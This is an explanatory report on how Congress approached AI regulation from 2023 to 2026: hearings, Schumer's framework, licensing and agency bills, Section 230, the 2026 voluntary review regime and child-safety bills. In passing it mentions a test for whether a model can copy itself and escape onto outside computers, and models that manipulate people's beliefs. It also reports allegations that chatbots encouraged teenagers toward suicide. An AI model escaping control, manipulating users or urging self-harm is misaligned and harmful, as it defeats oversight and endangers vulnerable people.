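# Lauren Feiner's CNBC coverage of the 2023 congressional push on AI regulation

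## Who is Lauren Feiner, and what was Congress doing about AI in 2023?

Lauren Feiner is a technology journalist who covered tech policy for the business news network CNBC in 2023, when the US Congress first seriously took up generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022, had drawn Congress's attention to the technology. Within six months of the release, OpenAI's chief executive had testified to senators under oath, and the Senate majority leader was circulating an outline for legislation. By the end of 2023, Congress had produced a framework and several bills and held a series of hearings and private forums, but it had not passed a general AI law.

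Feiner joined CNBC in 2018 as a general-assignment tech reporter and later moved to tech policy, working from Washington. In *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter*, Roush (2024) also mentions that she had a National Press Foundation fellowship on privacy and biometrics and has moderated at State of the Net, an internet policy conference. The Verge, a technology news site, hired her in January 2024, so she was at CNBC throughout 2023.

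Feiner's byline appears on two CNBC stories about the Senate's closed-door AI forums, dated 13 September and 23 October 2023, but it is hard to tell exactly which of CNBC's other AI stories she wrote. The credits are less clear for the spring. Fortune (2023), covering the Senate hearing of 16 May, mentioned that lawmakers who had dined with OpenAI's chief executive the night before told CNBC they were impressed, but it did not name a reporter. Stories are credited to Feiner below only if they carry her byline, and otherwise to CNBC. The account of events in Congress is based on the hearing record, official documents and other outlets' reporting, not on the text of CNBC's articles.

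### What ChatGPT changed in Washington

Federal AI policy began before ChatGPT was released. The White House science office had already published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", and a national advisory committee on AI had existed since 2022. In early 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

After ChatGPT came out, many more members of Congress began to care about AI, and they felt far behind. "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT," Democratic congressman Don Beyer told Goba (2023) in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, published in February. In March, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said of the AI boom that "something is coming" and "we aren't ready." By the end of that month, Axios (2023) was asking lawmakers whom they turned to for guidance, and found AI companies scrambling to inform their opinions.

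Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in his opening statement at the May 2023 hearing that the session could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness."

### Hearings, frameworks, bills and laws

Hawley was speaking at "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", a session held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Readers who don't know what such a session can do can easily misread much of the coverage from that spring.

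Members of Congress use hearings to collect information. The Congressional Research Service, in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), divides hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, and says all share this formal purpose. What members learn often shapes legislation even when the hearing is not legislative. Committees have only the powers their chamber delegates to them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its account of congressional oversight, and a subcommittee is a smaller group inside a committee. The senators in the room on 16 May could swear in witnesses, question them, send them written follow-up questions and print the answers, but they could not order OpenAI to do anything. A witness's agreement to an idea was testimony and had no legal effect.

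The word "oversight" in the hearing's title is a little odd. According to the U.S. Senate's guide, Congress has historically used oversight hearings to check on the executive branch and how it carries out laws. In May 2023 there was no federal law on chatbots for an agency to carry out, and the witnesses came from two companies and a university. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, described the hearing more accurately as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI."

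To write rules, though, a member of Congress has to introduce a bill, a legal text that Congress can vote on. The bill normally goes to a committee for a "markup", where, as *The Legislative Process* explains for the House, members propose amendments and vote on each. The committee then either reports the bill, which sends it to the full chamber, or tables it, which stops it. A reported bill still needs time on the floor. In the Senate, the majority leader controls the schedule, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to keep debate open. Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 51 Senate seats in 2023, so an AI bill needed at least nine Republican votes there, as well as passage in the Republican-controlled House.

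Both chambers must agree to identical text before a bill goes to the president, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and is rare, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the Service also warns that many bills do not follow the textbook order.

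A framework comes before a bill. It is a politician's list of what legislation should address, with no legal text to amend or vote on. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, unveiled a framework on June 21, 2023. A week earlier, Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill, which Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023). The bill would have made clear that Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, does not cover claims based on generative AI.

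The bill was short and had a sponsor from each party, but it did not pass. Later in the year Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to a press release from Hawley's office.

### From the April outline to the May hearing

On 13 April, before the hearings, Schumer was circulating a broad outline among experts, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the plan. It had four "guardrails". Three were disclosure rules that would require companies to identify who trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose where its data came from, and explain how it arrives at its responses. The fourth, "transparent and strong ethical boundaries", was vague. Axios noted that many experts wanted regulation to go much further. By mid-May, Schumer's plan also called for independent experts to test AI systems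 before release and for users to be able to see the results.

Congress's busiest week on AI that spring began on 15 May, when several panels held hearings. Two took place in the Senate on the same Tuesday, one held by the Judiciary subcommittee and the other titled "Artificial Intelligence in Government". The law firm Gibson Dunn covered both in *Oversight of AI* (2023). The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing got nearly all of the attention. Its printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present, including four who did not sit on the subcommittee.

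Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and be liable when they cause harm. For the most extreme risks, he was open to restrictions or bans.

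Hawley, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), was less specific. He asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said that nobody in the room knew. Dick Durbin of Illinois, chair of the full Judiciary Committee, said that the Senate was not designed for rapid technological change and that its purpose was "just the opposite: slow things down."

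Three witnesses testified. Sam Altman was the chief executive and a cofounder of OpenAI, and had earlier run the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired its AI ethics board. She asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation, which Akin Gump (2023), another law firm, summarized as rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was well known as a critic of the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. The proposals to license AI developers and create a new federal agency drew the most attention afterward.

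The hearing's record runs to more than 1,480 pages, over 1,200 of which are a single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The hearing was the first in a series. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counts six "Oversight of AI" hearings by the same subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. The later hearings covered principles for regulation, possible legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

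### Schumer's framework and the forums

Two days after the May 2023 hearing, Schumer announced a small bipartisan group to work toward a comprehensive bill. Its other members were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law supporting the US semiconductor industry that Schumer and Young had worked on together. NHPR's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition for AI law* reports that Heinrich hoped for a plan within that session of Congress, and that Young said the group was at the earliest stage of sharing ideas.

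The comparison with the CHIPS Act seems optimistic. That law mostly subsidized an industry, and coalitions are easier to build for subsidies than for rules about who may release what.

Schumer presented the next version, the SAFE Innovation framework, on 21 June in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that published the transcript (CSIS, 2023). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. The fifth part is innovation, which he called the "North Star".

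Schumer's security category covered threats from hostile states and extortionists, as well as the risk that AI might take workers' jobs. Accountability covered the tracking of children, racial bias in hiring, and payment for artists and writers whose work the systems use. Foundations referred to the foundations of democracy, especially elections. Schumer warned that campaigns could be using fake but believable footage of their opponents by the following year.

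Schumer treated explainability most carefully, but even there the framework was far from a bill. He wanted to require companies to show users, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another, though he conceded that even experts often do not know. He also did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, since that would expose their intellectual property. He asked companies and experts to come up with a fair solution that Congress could use. On innovation he mostly asked questions, such as how much federal intervention is needed, if any, and how to keep the field open to more than a few big companies. These questions are reasonable, but they are less specific than the list he had in April of things companies must disclose.

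In the other half of the speech, Schumer argued that ordinary hearings, with opening statements and senators asking questions five minutes at a time, could not produce the right policies before the technology changed again. He proposed "AI Insight Forums", where developers, executives, scientists, labor and civil rights advocates and skeptics would debate together. The topics would include copyright, the workforce, national security and doomsday scenarios. Axios pointed out the same day that committees would still have to do the legislating, and Schumer himself told the audience that success was "not guaranteed". Also that day, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to create an expert commission to study AI regulation.

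The first forum was a day-long meeting held behind closed doors on 13 September. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were among the nearly two dozen guests, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Altman also attended. Schumer counted more than 60 senators there, The Hill reported. He said that everyone in the room raised a hand when asked whether the government should regulate AI. But the participants reached no clear consensus on how to regulate it or which agency should be in charge, questions the witnesses had already discussed in May.

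Axios (2023) counted four committee hearings directly related to AI in the week of the first forum, and said that committee staff would do the real drafting, negotiating over each word out of public view.

The forums also changed the job of covering Congress because they were closed. A hearing leaves a transcript that anyone can check, but for a closed session the public depends on guest lists and what attendees say as they leave. Both stories known to be Feiner's are about these sessions. One covered the September gathering. The other, published the day before the second forum was held on 24 October, reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr would attend.

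## What did the licensing and agency proposals say, and what became of them?

The clearest plan for an AI agency at the May 2023 hearing was Altman's answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that many members of Congress don't understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could end up killing everyone. What two or three rules would they make if they were king or queen for a day? Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Altman's three:

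1. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the license away, and it would make sure developers complied with safety standards.
2. Those standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One example was whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

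Licensing was the most far-reaching of the three proposals because it would let officials stop a model's release, as well as learn what the model can do through tests and audits. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from a federal commission. Graham wanted an AI agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, and Altman agreed that it should have that power.

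### Which models would need a license?

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it regulates, and Altman suggested two ways to do so.

The easier option was a compute threshold, based on how much computation went into training a model. Altman said it would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. A fixed threshold would miss equally powerful models trained with less computation.

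Altman preferred a threshold based on a model's capabilities, which he said would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities should count, Altman first offered to follow up later, then gave two examples: a model that can persuade or manipulate people into changing their behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

These examples would work very differently in a law. Specialists can at least try to test whether a model helps with making a pathogen, but almost any chatbot can influence what somebody believes. Marcus had already told the senators about an unpublished paper in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, the persuasion threshold might have covered models already on the market.

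A developer can estimate a model's compute before training it, but can measure its capabilities only once there is something to test. Altman had suggested in his opening statement that licensing might cover development as well as release, and a compute threshold seems much easier to apply to development.

Both thresholds were meant to mostly exempt small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers. Altman told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that regulation should focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Smaller developers would still have to follow some rules, since a smaller model can also do great harm.

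### Marcus's agency and Montgomery's precision regulation

Marcus also wanted review before release, but he was more concerned with how many people would use a product. If a company planned to introduce something to 100 million people, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Kennedy called this a good suggestion, though he wasn't sure he agreed. Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before they go on sale. A developer would submit a safety case to show that the product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it.

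Marcus wanted a nimble agency that would keep reviewing AI products after release and could recall them. He also wanted funding for research on trustworthy AI. He told Dick Durbin that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could handle parts of the problem, but that a cabinet-level organization was probably needed because of the number of risks and the speed of change.

Marcus's plan would work well for a popular chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Scale is a poor guide to other dangers, though, because a model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon. Marcus seemed aware of this, since cybersecurity risks led him to also want outside review for AutoGPT, open-source software that gave language models access to the internet and to source code.

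Gary Marcus also wanted an international agency, and had argued for one in The Economist. He thought companies might support it because they would not want to train a separate, expensive model for each country's rules. Altman backed the idea and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that the US could use its power over the chip supply and the leading companies to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

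Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. Under IBM's proposal, which it called "precision regulation," the same model could face strict rules in one use and hardly any in another. Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strongest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and for the riskier uses they would have to publish or attest to assessments of bias and other effects on the public. She said the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, took a very similar approach.

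Graham asked Montgomery whether she agreed that an agency was needed. She said she had "some nuances" and wanted to build on what already existed. When he asked again whether an agency should regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." She was less firm on licenses, saying that some of these tools might need one. Graham said he couldn't understand how anyone could oppose an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever.

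Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, got further by pointing out that several federal agencies regulate cars. He asked whether Montgomery could imagine a nimble agency for AI alongside the existing ones, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." Booker then asked if she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She said yes, but described this as making sure Congress had the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology" and to understand new risks. This was a concession on the agency, but she did not give up precision regulation or endorse a general license for AI models.

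### Objections in the room

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't envision a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. She brought up a viral fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images, and she answered that this didn't need an entire licensing scheme.

Altman agreed, saying licensing was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, which can do most of what people can, rather than for what models could do in 2023. This narrowed his proposal a lot. Senators had spent much of the morning on election misinformation, copyright and jobs, and licensing much more powerful future models would not have solved any of those problems.

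Hirono saw a problem with Montgomery's plan to regulate uses, too. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and it was unclear how a regulator would separate the two. Neither licensing models nor regulating uses seems sufficient on its own, because licensing requires a regulator to predict what people will do with a model, and rules on uses may come only after a general-purpose model has reached the public.

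Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was more worried about enforcement. Congress could create ten agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise the companies would "run circles around" them. He counted five failures for every success in government regulation. He was still open to an agency, and suggested at the end of the hearing that the pace of technology might be a reason to have one. His objection applies to every version of the plan, since an agency has to be able to evaluate a model to make a sensible decision about its license.

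Montgomery's own objection was that a debate over a new agency should not slow down existing regulators, who could act on present risks. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. She was right to worry about delay, since Congress had still not created the agency three years later. Coons's reply is just as important, because existing regulators can't do much without adequate powers.

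Hawley doubted agencies for another reason, regulatory capture, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but warned that they can take a decade.

### Three written proposals

Two days after the hearing, Welch and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. The bill updated one that Bennet had introduced in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023), the sponsors had widened the definition of a digital platform to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. Bennet and Welch (2023), in *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked the expert staff for sustained regulation and mostly acted after harm had occurred.

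Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed on 27 July with the 158-page Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called it the first outline for a licensing agency of the kind Altman and Marcus had discussed. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley released a framework for a US AI Act through Blumenthal's office.

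| | Bennet-Welch bill | Warren-Graham bill | Blumenthal-Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Digital platforms, with extra rules for "systemically important" ones | "Dominant" platforms, defined partly by monthly users and annual sales; privacy rules also reach smaller companies | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition |
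| Main requirements | Rules that the commission would write; audits and explanations of algorithms for the most important platforms | A license, plus a yearly statement from top executives that the platform complies with the law | Registration and a license, with conditions on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting |
| Enforcement | A five-member commission that could investigate and fine | A new commission, with a licensing office that could revoke licenses | An independent oversight body that could audit companies, possibly with state attorneys general; private lawsuits |

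The Bennet-Welch bill left most of the detail to its commission, which would write rules with advice from a "Code Council" of technical experts and representatives of industry and civil society. That fits Welch's statement at the hearing that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. The sponsors' summary did not include a licensing requirement.

The Warren-Graham bill proposed a different kind of license from the one Altman had asked for. It would have applied to companies based on their size, so a small developer with a dangerous model would not have needed one. The licensing office could have revoked a license after "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that the company had not dealt with. Revocation would have punished a company's past behavior without testing whether a new model was safe.

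Lenhart found other gaps in the bill, which did not require platforms to disclose their training data publicly or give outside researchers access, and left unclear whether its privacy rules covered nonprofit AI developers. One argument for licensing by size was that requiring approval for high-risk products can keep new companies out of a market, and the bill avoided this by licensing only dominant companies.

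The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was the closest to Altman's answer to Kennedy, combining a license with testing before release and an oversight body with audit powers. But it named GPT-4, a model already in use, while Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for later systems. It also covered high-risk uses, which were part of Montgomery's approach. It would allow the private lawsuits Hawley had wanted in May, but it also included the sort of oversight body he had doubted, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

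The framework left Ossoff's question open because it used only the word "sophisticated", with no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities. Developers could not have known whether they needed a license until that word was defined.

### How the 2023 proposals ended

Neither bill passed, and both lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. In January 2024, all four sponsors had written to Schumer asking for a new agency. In the letter, Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) compared the moment to the creation of the Food and Drug Administration in 1906, the Federal Communications Commission in 1934 and the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan was only a framework, so it could not come to a vote.

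The bills' breadth may have made them harder to pass, because a senator who wanted only safety tests for advanced models had to accept a great deal else. In their letter, the sponsors said it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the wider threats from the technology industry, so their bills also covered competition, privacy and social media. According to Lenhart, the Warren-Graham bill might even have forced Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses.

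### Altman in 2025 and 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China. The chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the US to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the EU's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (*Transcript*, introduced by Lima-Strong, 2025). Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, he said he didn't think so, but that it could be helpful.

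Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but he had become more afraid that it could go too far. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should depend on risk, which is close to what Montgomery had said in 2023.

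Still, this was a big change, because a license that requires a model to pass tests is a form of prior approval, and Altman had put it first on his list two years earlier. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, also noted that Altman said little about AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

In June 2026 Altman was in Washington again, asking Congress to fund AI testing but not to require approval. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, citing people familiar with Altman's message, reported that he wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. This would help with Blumenthal's worry about expertise but would not give the government the power to refuse approval. PYMNTS's *Sam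 Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* reported that on 29 July Altman supported legislation on AI and cybersecurity without committing to mandatory vetting of frontier models, the most advanced ones.

By September OpenAI was asking Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", with requirements based on capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party audits.

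OpenAI has returned to much of Altman's 2023 plan, including mandatory tests, outside audits and a threshold based on capabilities. It is less clear whether it has returned to licensing. An evaluation gate could amount to government approval if officials decide which models pass, or to something much weaker if the companies decide. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set a more ambitious goal, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

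Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He said it had not done so because of the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation.

### How federal review works in late 2026

The federal government now reviews some frontier models before release, under a nominally voluntary process. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies for access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The government can also choose "trusted partners" to get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Federal agencies had until 1 August to work out how to assess the models.

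OpenAI went through the process with Astra, the first model it had designated as having "critical" cyber capabilities. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it." The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders have little way of knowing what officials test for or what would happen if a company refused.

A second arrangement is an accord between the White House and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, unveiled on 29 September with an executive order on "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order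 and industry accord*.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. Its officials have since met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

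This looks a bit like the independent audits Altman proposed in 2023, but without a licensing agency that could revoke a company's license. The companies hire the auditors.

Members of Congress have kept writing bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens across both chambers in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three serious ones in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

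- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It would rely on independent organizations to verify safety.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors include Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
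- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also uses independent verifiers but has no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman proposed in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which implies that the voluntary review is an approval process in practice. If they are right, the US already has something like licensing, but no law defines which models need approval or on what grounds officials can refuse it.

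The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. None of them is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to start again in the next one.

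## What lessons did lawmakers draw from social media?

Most of the senators who spoke at the May 2023 hearing brought up social media, almost always as something Congress had got wrong. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* said the session at times felt as much about making up for earlier tech hearings as about AI. But the senators had different mistakes in mind, which suggest different kinds of law.

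Blumenthal and Coons thought Congress's mistake was acting too late. According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the threats became real. Coons expected the effects of generative AI, good and bad, to be orders of magnitude larger than those of social media, so he thought Congress must not be as late again. This is probably the easiest lesson to agree on, because lawmakers can accept it without agreeing on what the law should do.

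Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, thought Congress should already have passed a national law on online privacy and data security. Ossoff asked Altman what such a law should contain. Altman said users should be able to delete their data easily and to keep companies from training on it. Ossoff then asked how this would work for information that companies collect from the open web, and Altman explained that he had meant only what people type into the system. A law limited to that data would have done little about personal information already on public websites.

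Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said social media companies had invested too little in moderating content in languages other than English, and he worried that AI companies would do the same. Altman replied that GPT-4 worked well in many languages and that OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government to include Icelandic. His reply only partly answered Padilla, who had also pointed out that most research on fairness problems in language models was about English. A model can write fluent Spanish and still be more biased, or worse at refusing harmful requests, in Spanish than in English.

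Booker was most worried about market concentration. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, another AI developer, so the companies that already dominated the internet might dominate AI too. Altman agreed that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, though he saw some benefit in having fewer to watch. He also said many startups were building products on OpenAI's models. Booker had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and seen them fail "time and time again." He had reason to be skeptical, since a startup that builds on OpenAI's models still depends on OpenAI.

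### Section 230 and the billboard

Durbin and Graham focused on lawsuits. Durbin said the government had tended to leave online platforms alone to give a new industry room to grow, including through Section 230's protection from liability. He wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome.

Graham explained the law by asking whether someone slandered on a billboard can sue the billboard company as well as the slanderer. He said Congress had basically answered no for the internet, to let it flourish. He then described a mother who tells a social media company three times that other users are bullying her child on its app, in violation of its terms of use. The company doesn't respond, the child dies by suicide, and the family can't sue.

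The second example is harder to defend than the first. Under ordinary law, a billboard owner can sometimes be liable for leaving up a sign it knows is defamatory, but courts have generally read Section 230 to protect a platform even after someone complains.

Marcus then pointed out "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content." Section 230, as quoted in the magazine Reason, protects a service from being treated as the speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." A user who posts a lie on Facebook is such a provider, but it's hard to identify one when a chatbot makes up the lie.

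In one of Marcus's examples, a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. If a person had posted the accusation on a social network, the professor could have sued that person. The chatbot's accusation had no human author, so if Section 230 protected the developer, the professor might have had nobody to sue.

Altman did not claim this protection. He told Graham that Section 230 wasn't the right framework and that the industry and Congress needed to find "a totally new approach." When Durbin asked what lessons Section 230 held for AI, Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer, but that responsibility should fall on the developer, the user, and any company that builds a product in between. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond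 his legal expertise.

Montgomery was more specific, saying IBM wanted a company's protection from liability to depend on whether it had taken reasonable care. When Marcus said that nobody really knew whether Section 230 covered generative AI, Hawley answered that Congress could easily say it didn't. The following month, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do so.

### Is a chatbot like social media?

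Altman objected to the comparison with social media. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to say where voters should go instead. ChatGPT gave a made-up address. Altman said it was tempting to think about this in terms of social media, "but this is not social media." He described ChatGPT as a "single player experience," a tool that one person uses to produce content, and said that person could check the result or ask for another version.

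Altman was right that ChatGPT differs from a social network in an important way. ChatGPT answered one person at a time, while a social network decides which posts to show to millions of people. But he conceded that ChatGPT's output could still spread through social media, so the difference wouldn't help much with the problem Klobuchar raised. His better answer was that OpenAI could detect someone producing fake tweets in bulk, even if a single tweet looked harmless.

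The comparison is stronger for business incentives. Hawley said that platforms make money by competing for attention, and that an AI system trained on personal data might learn exactly what would hold each person's attention. Altman agreed this was a concern, but said OpenAI was not building such profiles or trying to get people to use ChatGPT more. The company would "love it if they use it less," he said, because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. He later told Ossoff that OpenAI tried not to design systems that maximize engagement, and mentioned the shortage again. The shortage was an odd reassurance, since it would last only until OpenAI could get more chips.

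Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied. He said there might be people the company could not serve any other way, but that he really liked subscriptions. Marcus had already told Hawley that highly targeted advertising was "definitely going to come," whether or not OpenAI did it.

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free version or its cheapest subscription. Altman had not promised Booker that OpenAI would never run ads, but he had told Ossoff that OpenAI was "not an advertising based model" and so differed from social media. That difference is now smaller. A company that sells ads earns more when people spend more time with its product. Lawmakers therefore have more reason than they did in 2023 to check whether OpenAI designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention, though the ads don't prove that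 it does.

### The September 2023 hearing

The same subcommittee met again on 12 September 2023, the day before Schumer's first closed forum. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reported that Hawley said Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world," with disastrous results. Blumenthal warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if lawmakers acted too late.

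William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it was too late to contain AI. A model can fit on a USB drive, he said, and developers can train one at a data center anywhere in the world, so governments can regulate how people use AI but not whether anyone creates it. This is another difference from social media. A social network is valuable because its users are all in one place, which makes it fairly easy for a regulator to find, while a copied model can run without the developer's knowledge.

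Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, suggested relying on existing laws, such as product liability and consumer protection. Product liability lets people sue over a defective product even if Congress has written no rules for that type of product. His suggestion got less attention than licensing, but it is closest to what has happened since.

### Chatbots and children

At the May 2023 hearing, Ossoff warned Altman that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their systems to engage everyone, including children. He advised Altman to "get way ahead of this issue." Altman said that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. He admitted that people got around such rules all the time, and said OpenAI therefore tried to make the product safe for children who used it anyway.

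In 2025, parents told a Senate committee that this kind of protection had failed. According to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide. Megan Garcia made a similar allegation about her 14-year-old son and Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters.

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. Civil liberties groups called the language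 too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

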